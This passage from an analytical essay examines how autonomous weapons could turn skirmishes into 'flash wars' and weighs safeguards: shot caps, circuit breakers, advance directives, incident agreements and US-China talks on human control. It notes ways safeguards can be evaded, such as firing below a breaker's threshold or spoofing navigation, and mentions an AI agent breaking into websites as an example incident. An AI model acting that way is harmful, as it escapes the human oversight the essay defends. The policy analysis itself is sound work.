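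Drones could also lead to more clashes. The Forge gives the example of a Russian fighter that collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea in 2023 while trying to dump fuel on it. *The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) argues that drones make conflict more frequent but each conflict less likely to escalate. The risk of war depends on both effects. If drones tripled the number of clashes and halved the chance that each became a war, the risk would rise by half.

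### When the first exchange is large

A leader can take a day to respond to the loss of a drone, but may have less time after losing much of a fleet. Correlates of War, a dataset that many political scientists use, counts a conflict between states as a war once it has caused 1,000 battle deaths within a year. A modern destroyer carries about 300 people and a large aircraft carrier about 5,000. A clash that sank several ships could therefore pass this threshold before any leader had made a decision.

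The losses would also change the decision. Suppose A and B each have 20 warships near a strait, and in the first ten minutes A loses eight and B loses two. A's president can still order a halt, but her 12 remaining ships face 18 that could attack again at any moment. If A is going to fight at all, it could lose more ships by waiting. B's president knows this and has a reason to attack first. Although neither president wanted to fight that morning, either could now deliberately order a wider war, as Blainey would expect.

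Reiter's count suggests that leaders seldom attack out of this kind of fear. He thought one reason was that striking first makes a state look like the aggressor and may lose it support. This restraint would be weaker after a flash war, because each government could say the other's weapons had already attacked it.

### Was the attack ordered?

Leaders will also want to know whether anyone ordered the attack. The Forge argues that governments are more likely to read a machine's error as intentional during a crisis, and cites the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. Iran's leaders called the shootdown deliberate, and Ayatollah Khomeini urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America. But about two weeks after the shootdown, Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Its leaders' disbelief that the shootdown was an accident created lasting hostility but did not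 lead to a war with the United States.

Whether a leader takes a missile launch for an accident or a deliberate attack depends on how likely they thought each was beforehand. Suppose 90 per cent of accidental launches involve a single missile, but only 5 per cent of deliberate attacks do. A single missile is then 18 times as likely in an accident as in an attack. A leader who had thought the two equally likely would, after seeing a single missile, put the chance of a deliberate attack at about 5 per cent. In a crisis, a leader who had thought an attack nine times as likely as an accident would still put that chance at about 33 per cent.

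A software fault shared by many batteries could remove even this clue. A leader who had put the chance of an attack at 90 per cent would have no reason to lower that estimate, and the operators on the other side might need hours to find out what had gone wrong.

### Orders given in advance

The objection is weakest when leaders have already given the order to retaliate. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. Its officers had been out of contact with their command for two days, and some thought war had begun. According to the lawyer Nathan Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020), the submarine carried nuclear torpedoes and had prior authority to use them without asking Moscow. The Americans did not know this. Soviet rules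 required the second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, to consent to a launch, and he refused.

On the same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's authorisation. President Kennedy did not retaliate, but he told his advisers that if more planes came under fire, the United States should destroy the missile sites. He could still have changed his mind after a second shootdown, whereas an automated system given the same instruction would have launched the strike.

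Advance orders can also outlast the reason for them. Leys recalls the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought in January 1815 because they did not know their governments had signed a peace treaty. An autonomous submarine that lost contact with its commanders could similarly sink a ship after a ceasefire. The other side might then conclude that the ceasefire was a trick.

How likely a local clash is to become a war depends on how a country commands its forces. Pottinger and Turpin describe China's military command as one of the most centralised in the world, which makes unauthorised escalation less likely. Some foreign analysts consider this centralisation a weakness in wartime, because units may wait for orders that never arrive. A government that shares this worry has a reason to delegate authority when it expects the enemy to cut its communications, which is also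 when a mistaken attack would be most dangerous.

### Strikes that threaten nuclear forces

A conventional exchange could also damage systems that a nuclear power relies on for deterrence, because some radars, satellites and command posts serve both conventional and nuclear forces. In 2018 James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this problem *entanglement*. A munition like Harpy could hit one of these shared radars while working as intended.

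In recent cases the attacked country has not responded with nuclear weapons. Ukrainian drones hit a Russian early-warning radar in May 2024 and damaged nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025. But Russia knew that Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a closer test, because both countries have them. One of the air bases India struck, Nur Khan, is near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, the defence minister then denied that one had been called, and the fighting stopped within hours. Fear of nuclear war may have helped to end it, but the crisis moved more slowly than a flash war would, which gave leaders time to act on that fear.

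No country is known to let software launch nuclear weapons in response to conventional losses. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if a nuclear attack killed its leaders, and even that system reportedly left the final decision to officers in a bunker. Automated conventional weapons are more likely to cause nuclear use indirectly, by damaging warning or command systems so quickly that leaders fear they will soon be unable to retaliate.

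### Machine error and the law of self-defence

International law could give leaders a way to de-escalate after a machine fires by mistake. The United Nations Charter lets a state use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Many lawyers also accept *anticipatory* self-defence, or using force just before an attack lands. Leys applies the traditional test, the Caroline standard, which requires the need for force to be "instant, overwhelming" and to leave no time for deliberation. He asks how the law would treat an autonomous weapon that fires first because it wrongly detects an attack.

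He concludes that the mistake would be no excuse. The International Court of Justice has held that self-defence must be a necessary response to an armed attack, and that judges decide objectively whether it was. If there was no attack, the state that fired has broken the law, even if its weapon's error was reasonable.

But the victim may not have a right to shoot back either. The right of self-defence arises after an "armed attack", and in a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that sending armed fighters can count as one but supplying weapons does not. The court has also been reluctant to treat damage from naval mines as an armed attack. Leys therefore thinks it unclear whether a shot that no commander ordered would count. He acknowledges that this reading is open to doubt, because the court has not ruled out that mining a single warship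 might be an armed attack.

Self-defence has to be proportionate, so the target of the attack matters too. Leys argues that an attack that threatens only an uncrewed weapon may not justify a response that would endanger people. Such a rule would support the restraint that Lin-Greenberg's drone teams showed.

Leys sees a political use for these gaps. A government that wants to avoid war can treat the attack as a glitch, accept compensation and tell its public that nobody meant it. In 2019, Trump suggested that a "loose and stupid" officer had shot down the Global Hawk by mistake, which offered Iran a similar explanation whether or not it was true.

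Both sides would have to accept that a glitch caused the attack, and a government that attacked on purpose could make the same claim. Proof may be hard to find, since a munition like Harpy destroys itself along with any data it hasn't sent to another unit. Leys also notes that if a state can disown its weapon's first shot, it may try to avoid accountability for the weapon's atrocities as well. Legal arguments help only leaders who have time to use them, so they cannot slow two weapons that are already exchanging fire.

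### Which step could run without a fresh decision?

Some steps from skirmish to war need less political involvement than others.

| Step | Could it run without a fresh political decision? |
|---|---|
| The unit under attack returns fire | Yes, under ordinary self-defence rules |
| Nearby ships, aircraft or batteries join in | Yes, if they have standing orders to defend each other |
| Forces strike bases on the other side's territory | Only if leaders have authorised it in advance |
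| A government opens a new front or invades | No, because it has to prepare and move large forces |
| A state uses nuclear weapons | Very unlikely, unless it has delegated authority to do so |

Striking the other side's territory is the escalation step to watch. Indian and Pakistani leaders seem to have kept that decision for themselves in 2019 and 2025, and Pakistan chose not to strike in 2022. As long as both governments keep control of that decision, an automated exchange can kill many people but should remain a local battle unless somebody decides to escalate.

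A local clash could turn into a war without a new decision if both governments had approved wider strikes in advance, if their weapons were set to launch those strikes when any unit was attacked, and if nobody could cancel the orders in time. The forces would also need enough loaded weapons within range. No country has publicly announced such an arrangement, though governments would have reasons to keep one secret. Two governments might arrive at one during a crisis by trying to show resolve, which is why players in RAND's game chose full auto.

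Each government could still say that its leaders had decided on the retaliation, but they would have decided before they knew what had set it off.

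## Which safeguards address what human control leaves open?

A government can reduce this danger without a treaty or a rival's consent by changing its own weapons' settings and the orders it gives in advance. The useful changes mostly affect quantities from the earlier calculations: how fast a weapon fires, how many rounds it may use, how long a fault lasts before someone corrects it, and R, the average number of return shots each shot provokes.

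### Limits on shots, area and time

A cap on automatic shots can end an exchange even if only one side has it. Suppose A's ship may fire four shots at B's forces before it has to wait for a person, while B has no cap and fires 1.5 shots for each one it receives. A fires at most four shots and B replies with at most six, so the exchange ends after at most ten. If neither side had a cap and both fired 1.5 shots for each one received, the exchange would pass 30 shots in half a minute. This again depends on B firing only in reply. A cap on each weapon is also much weaker than a cap on the fleet, since ten ships with four shots each could fire 40 and draw 60 in return.

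The cap should not count shots at incoming missiles. Otherwise an attacker could use it up with four cheap decoys and then send a real missile. With that exception, a government could also tell its rival what the cap is without exposing itself to this tactic.

Slower firing limits the effects of faults in a similar way. If a battery must wait 20 seconds between shots and its crew needs 20 seconds to stop it, the battery fires about one wrong shot instead of four. But it could engage only two of eight missiles arriving over 40 seconds, so a forced delay is better suited to offensive weapons than to defensive ones.

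Limits on where and for how long weapons may operate make opposing weapons less likely to meet. They help little in a strait that both navies have to use, and the area limits work only if the weapon's navigation system is accurate. Sauer recalls that in 2011 Iran seems to have hijacked an American drone by feeding it false satellite-navigation signals. Such signals could lead a drone to fire from outside its permitted area while its computer showed it inside.

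An automatic shut-off can stop a faulty weapon sooner because nobody has to notice the fault first. Software could withdraw permission to fire when two sensors disagree, a self-test fails or the weapon is firing more often than its commander expected. An adversary who learns these conditions will try to create them. For example, if a weapon disarms when it loses its radio link, an adversary can disarm it by jamming the link. It would be safer for a weapon that loses its link to fall back to shooting only at incoming missiles.

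### Weapons that only defend

Restricting automatic fire to incoming missiles lowers R directly. In Sauer's example, a frigate's automatic mode can fire only at anti-ship missiles, and the crew switches it on for brief periods in open sea. He considers the ship under human control even while it selects its own targets.

It can be hard to decide what counts as incoming. An armed drone on a one-way attack can look much like a drone taking photographs, and a nervous crew may want to shoot at both. In the imagined standoff at sea, A's uncrewed boat confused the two. Because nobody was on board, its commander could have ordered it to hold fire and accepted the risk that it would be hit. Advocates of autonomous weapons, whose case Sauer sets out before rejecting it, argue that machines can always delay returning fire because they have no instinct to save themselves. Governments do not seem eager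 to use this advantage. The Pentagon has made it easier to approve supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and Türkiye wants to keep automatic self-protection.

### Staggered updates

Updating a few batteries at a time can keep a software fault from reaching all of them at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, although the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. CrowdStrike then promised to release such updates in stages.

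An air force could do the same. In the earlier example of ten batteries with the same fault, updating two of them first would reduce the number of wrong shots from 40 to 8, provided the fault appeared during the trial. Many faults would not, because only a real attack or an unusual radar reflection triggers them. Sauer also warns that newer and older software running side by side can interact and produce new errors. In wartime, commanders will want to install an urgent correction everywhere at once, particularly if the enemy has found a weakness in the old version.

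### Instructions fixed in advance

People set all these limits in advance, for situations they will not be able to follow. In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt (2023) proposes a formal way to do this, based on the medical advance care directive, in which people record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. An "advance control directive" would record what an autonomous system may do when events move too fast for its commanders. It could also cover very slow operations, such as an uncrewed submarine's long voyage, where no human could stay attentive.

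Devitt proposes that commanders train with the system and study it in simulation before issuing a directive. They would slow down a fast system, such as an automated cyber defence, until they could examine each decision, and speed up a slow one. She does not specify what a directive should permit, and she leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for this method to work.

Her main concern is to keep somebody morally and legally responsible, which would not by itself prevent escalation. A commander could take full responsibility for a directive to fire three shots for every one received. But a directive could lower R if it listed replies the commander rules out in advance, such as any strike on the rival's territory or any missile fired in response to a lost drone. The slow simulation could help commanders write that list if it included both sides' weapons, though they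 would still have to guess the rival's rules. Stepping through the imagined standoff one shot at a time would show them how an order to hit back at any attacker turned one lost drone into six missiles.

A weapon applies its instructions even when they no longer make sense, whereas a medical directive has doctors and relatives to interpret it. Horowitz and Scharre describe the general problem in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), writing that people can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while commanders who deploy autonomous systems in a crisis limit their own options. An expiry time would help a little. If the permission to return fire lapsed after 12 hours, somebody would have to look at the situation again before renewing it. However, a ship cut off from its headquarters would lose the permission just when it might need it.

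### A circuit breaker for the battlefield

Brown, Gould and Hamilton want something that acts on both sides at once. In their essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, they propose a military version of the market's circuit breakers. It has three parts:

- **A measure of escalation**, which could combine growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use.
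- **A threshold**, which fighting would cross if it escalated too quickly.
- **A pause**, during which autonomous weapons and decision-support systems would stop or scale back offensive action. Surveillance would continue, so that commanders could see what was happening and decide what to do.

International treaties would require every military AI system to contain the mechanism.

The breaker is attractive because it doesn't have to wait for a human to react. If it tripped at ten shots, an exchange with an R of 1.5 and a five-second delay would stop after about 20 seconds, though missiles already in the air would keep flying. But the indicators that Brown, Gould and Hamilton suggest would not change that quickly. Armies add troops and open fronts over hours or days, and two ships could empty their launchers without either happening. To stop a flash war, a breaker would have to count launches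 or targets hit.

The two sides would then have to count the same things. If A's sensors register ten launches, enough to trigger a pause, and B's register only seven, only A's weapons pause. A shared signal could make both sides pause together, but an enemy could jam or fake it. Brown, Gould and Hamilton admit that combat has no central authority to trip a breaker for everybody. Their treaty would instead put a breaker inside each weapon, so each government would have to trust that its enemy had not removed the breakers from its own weapons.

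Proponents of circuit breakers cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as proof that states can cooperate on this scale. Its inspectors can count barrels and watch people destroy them, but a circuit breaker is software that a technician could disable after the inspectors left. Even inspections of physical stocks have not guaranteed compliance. Syria joined the organisation in 2013, and investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017.

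If the breaker trips at ten shots in a minute, an attacker can fire nine a minute, or 540 an hour, without triggering a pause. A second limit of 50 shots a day would still allow 49, which the attacker could aim at the most important targets. Brown, Gould and Hamilton foresee this kind of attacker and suggest that the measure should also detect subtler aggression and that defenders should be allowed to respond proportionally. But a proportional response may not calm things down. If each shot draws one in return, R is exactly 1, and the exchange continues without growing or dying out until one side runs out of missiles or decides to stop. Each side's software would probably also classify its own side as the defender.

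The objection that an attacker could stay below the threshold is still weaker than it looks. If the breaker restrains only automatic fire, an hour is long enough for commanders to see what is happening and order a response themselves. The breaker is meant to stop rapid escalation, and armed forces would still need other ways to stop a slow attack.

An attacker who wants to trip the circuit breaker is harder to deal with. It could sink the ships guarding an island in the first few seconds, then use the pause to keep the defender from responding. Brown, Gould and Hamilton accept that defenders might suffer short-term tactical defeats, and argue that this is better than a skirmish becoming a wider war. That tradeoff may be worthwhile in a clash over an empty reef, but a small country that could lose its capital in a day would be foolish to accept it.

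A government could set up a less demanding national version by connecting its own ships so that, after a set number of launches across the whole fleet, their software stopped choosing new targets but kept shooting down missiles and obeying human orders. The two sides would not halt simultaneously, but this version needs no referee, and an attacker could not use it to freeze the defence. Brown, Gould and Hamilton also want the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to simulate escalation and test breakers. Such tests could show how often a given threshold would be reached in an ordinary battle. Nobody seems to have published that figure.

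### Rules for encounters

Rivals have previously agreed on how their forces should behave near each other. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union barred captains from simulating attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. It also introduced signals for ships manoeuvring close together and yearly meetings between the two navies. It did not limit how many ships or weapons either side could have.

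Such rules do not change R, but they reduce the number of situations in which someone might fire the first shot. They depend on both sides wanting to avoid trouble. In February 1988, while the agreement was in force, Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, but nobody fired.

The agreement was written for crewed ships and aircraft. The Russian fighter that harassed an American Reaper drone in 2023 would have broken it if the drone had carried a crew, according to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*. Horowitz and Scharre have proposed an agreement on autonomous incidents to fill such gaps. It could set minimum distances between armed drones, or define a signal for vessels to show that they are on automatic fire.

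The proposal has so far led to research but no agreement. Founders Pledge, which advises charitable donors, gave CNAS $100,000 to study its feasibility. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* recounts that, at a workshop the grant made possible, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for autonomous systems that day than on all previous days combined. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) then examined such measures for uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific. Horowitz (2026) still presented the agreement as a possibility in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describing it as a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning.

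Confidence-building measures are steps that rivals take to reduce hostility and avoid misunderstandings. According to Lawfare, states have returned to them because treaties and bans have become politically harder to make or keep. War on the Rocks reports that in scenario exercises, these measures looked as if they might not work once a full crisis had begun. That is a reason to agree on distances and signals before a crisis, so that navies have already practised them.

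### What governments have promised

The United States initiated the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 60 countries have endorsed by Horowitz's count. China and Russia do not appear to be among them. The declaration calls for safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. An off switch lets operators correct a failure sooner, but it does not address the case of B's frigate in the imagined standoff, which returned fire as its commanders intended. The declaration is also voluntary, so a state can ignore it without breaking any law.

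In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz. The agreement does not cover the conventional strikes that could push a leader towards that decision.

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. Both include the channel, but the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. Neither quoted passage defines an incident.

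By 17 November the United States and China had not said publicly who would staff their planned AI incident channel, what they would have to report or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold. He expected the likely triggers to include an AI agent breaking into websites. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested, as another example, an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital.

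Both examples concern software that gets out of control, and a navy might not think to report a mistaken missile launch through a channel built for such software failures. The people in charge of the talks also work on economic policy. According to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan by 聯合新聞網, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the September round, and officials prepared the next one, due on 27 November, within the two countries' trade consultations. A warning about a naval clash would have to pass from these officials to the commanders at sea.

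Automatic weapons can fire before anyone has time to use a hotline. In the automatic version of the standoff, six missiles were in the air before A's supervisor recognised the mistake. A call could not have prevented those launches, but it could have helped the two governments decide what to do next. A hotline also works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

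Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

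If the promise is what Bessent says it is, it could still matter, because it covers the steps that turn a local clash into a war. Bombing bases on the other side's territory plausibly counts as a major operation, though firing one missile from an uncrewed boat does not. The wording also leaves a large gap, because a president who approves an automatic retaliation plan in advance has been involved in whatever it later does. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or widen a war. Negotiators would need such scenarios to decide which orders a leader may not give in advance.

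### Checking that the other side complies

Earlier arms control treaties relied on counting. Sauer cites the treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe, which defined categories of military hardware and capped their numbers. Inspectors cannot count autonomy, because software can add it to almost any weapon without changing its appearance. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists several factors that affect whether an agreement is feasible, including how clear it is about what states must refrain from, whether compliance can be verified, and how many countries have to take part.

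On those criteria, rules about visible conduct look more promising than rules about code. A captain can see whether a rival's armed boat stays five kilometres away and record any violation. Two navies could begin by applying such a rule in one strait. A promise to fire no more than four automatic shots is just as clear, but the other side can't detect a violation until the fifth shot has been fired.

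Records could help after an incident. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that armed forces keep tamper-proof logs of each engagement and lodge a digital fingerprint of them with a treaty organisation. Investigators could later use the fingerprint to confirm that a log had not been altered, and they would not need to see the log's contents beforehand. This would support a government's claim that a glitch had fired a missile. But the government would have to show investigators the log, which might reveal how its weapons choose targets, and the investigation could take much longer than the fighting.

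### The fear of being slower

A government that dislikes automatic fire may still adopt it because it expects its rival to do so. Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made faster decisions, even bad ones. Horowitz and Scharre call this an "arms race in speed" and add that the same fear can lead armed forces to skimp on testing. Each side then fields unreliable weapons because it thinks the other is about to do the same.

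Brown, Gould and Hamilton's comparison with the prisoner's dilemma implies that switching on automatic return fire is the better choice whatever the other side does. That may be too pessimistic, because a government that switches it on alone still risks an unwanted war. Suppose governments A and B are in a crisis, and A loses nothing if neither uses automatic return fire, 2 if only A does, 6 if both do and 10 if only B does. If *p* is the chance that B holds back, A expects to lose 10(1 − *p*) by holding back and 2*p* + 6(1 − *p*) by switching it on. Holding back is the better choice for A if *p* is above two-thirds.

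The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how mutual restraint can fail even when it would benefit both sides. Two governments that each put *p* at 50 per cent would switch on and lose 6 each, although neither would have lost anything if both had held back. Inspections, signals and a record of good conduct can raise *p*.

Sauer argues that restraint is in the great powers' own interest, because software spreads so easily that no country is likely to keep a lead in autonomous weapons for long. But Horowitz and Scharre note that restraint has often collapsed under the pressures of war, even when both sides wanted it.

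A government can also make restraint less dangerous for itself. Suppose A spreads out its ships and adds interceptors, so that it loses 7 instead of 10 if it alone holds back. Restraint is then its better choice as long as it thinks the chance that B will also hold back is at least a little more than one-third.
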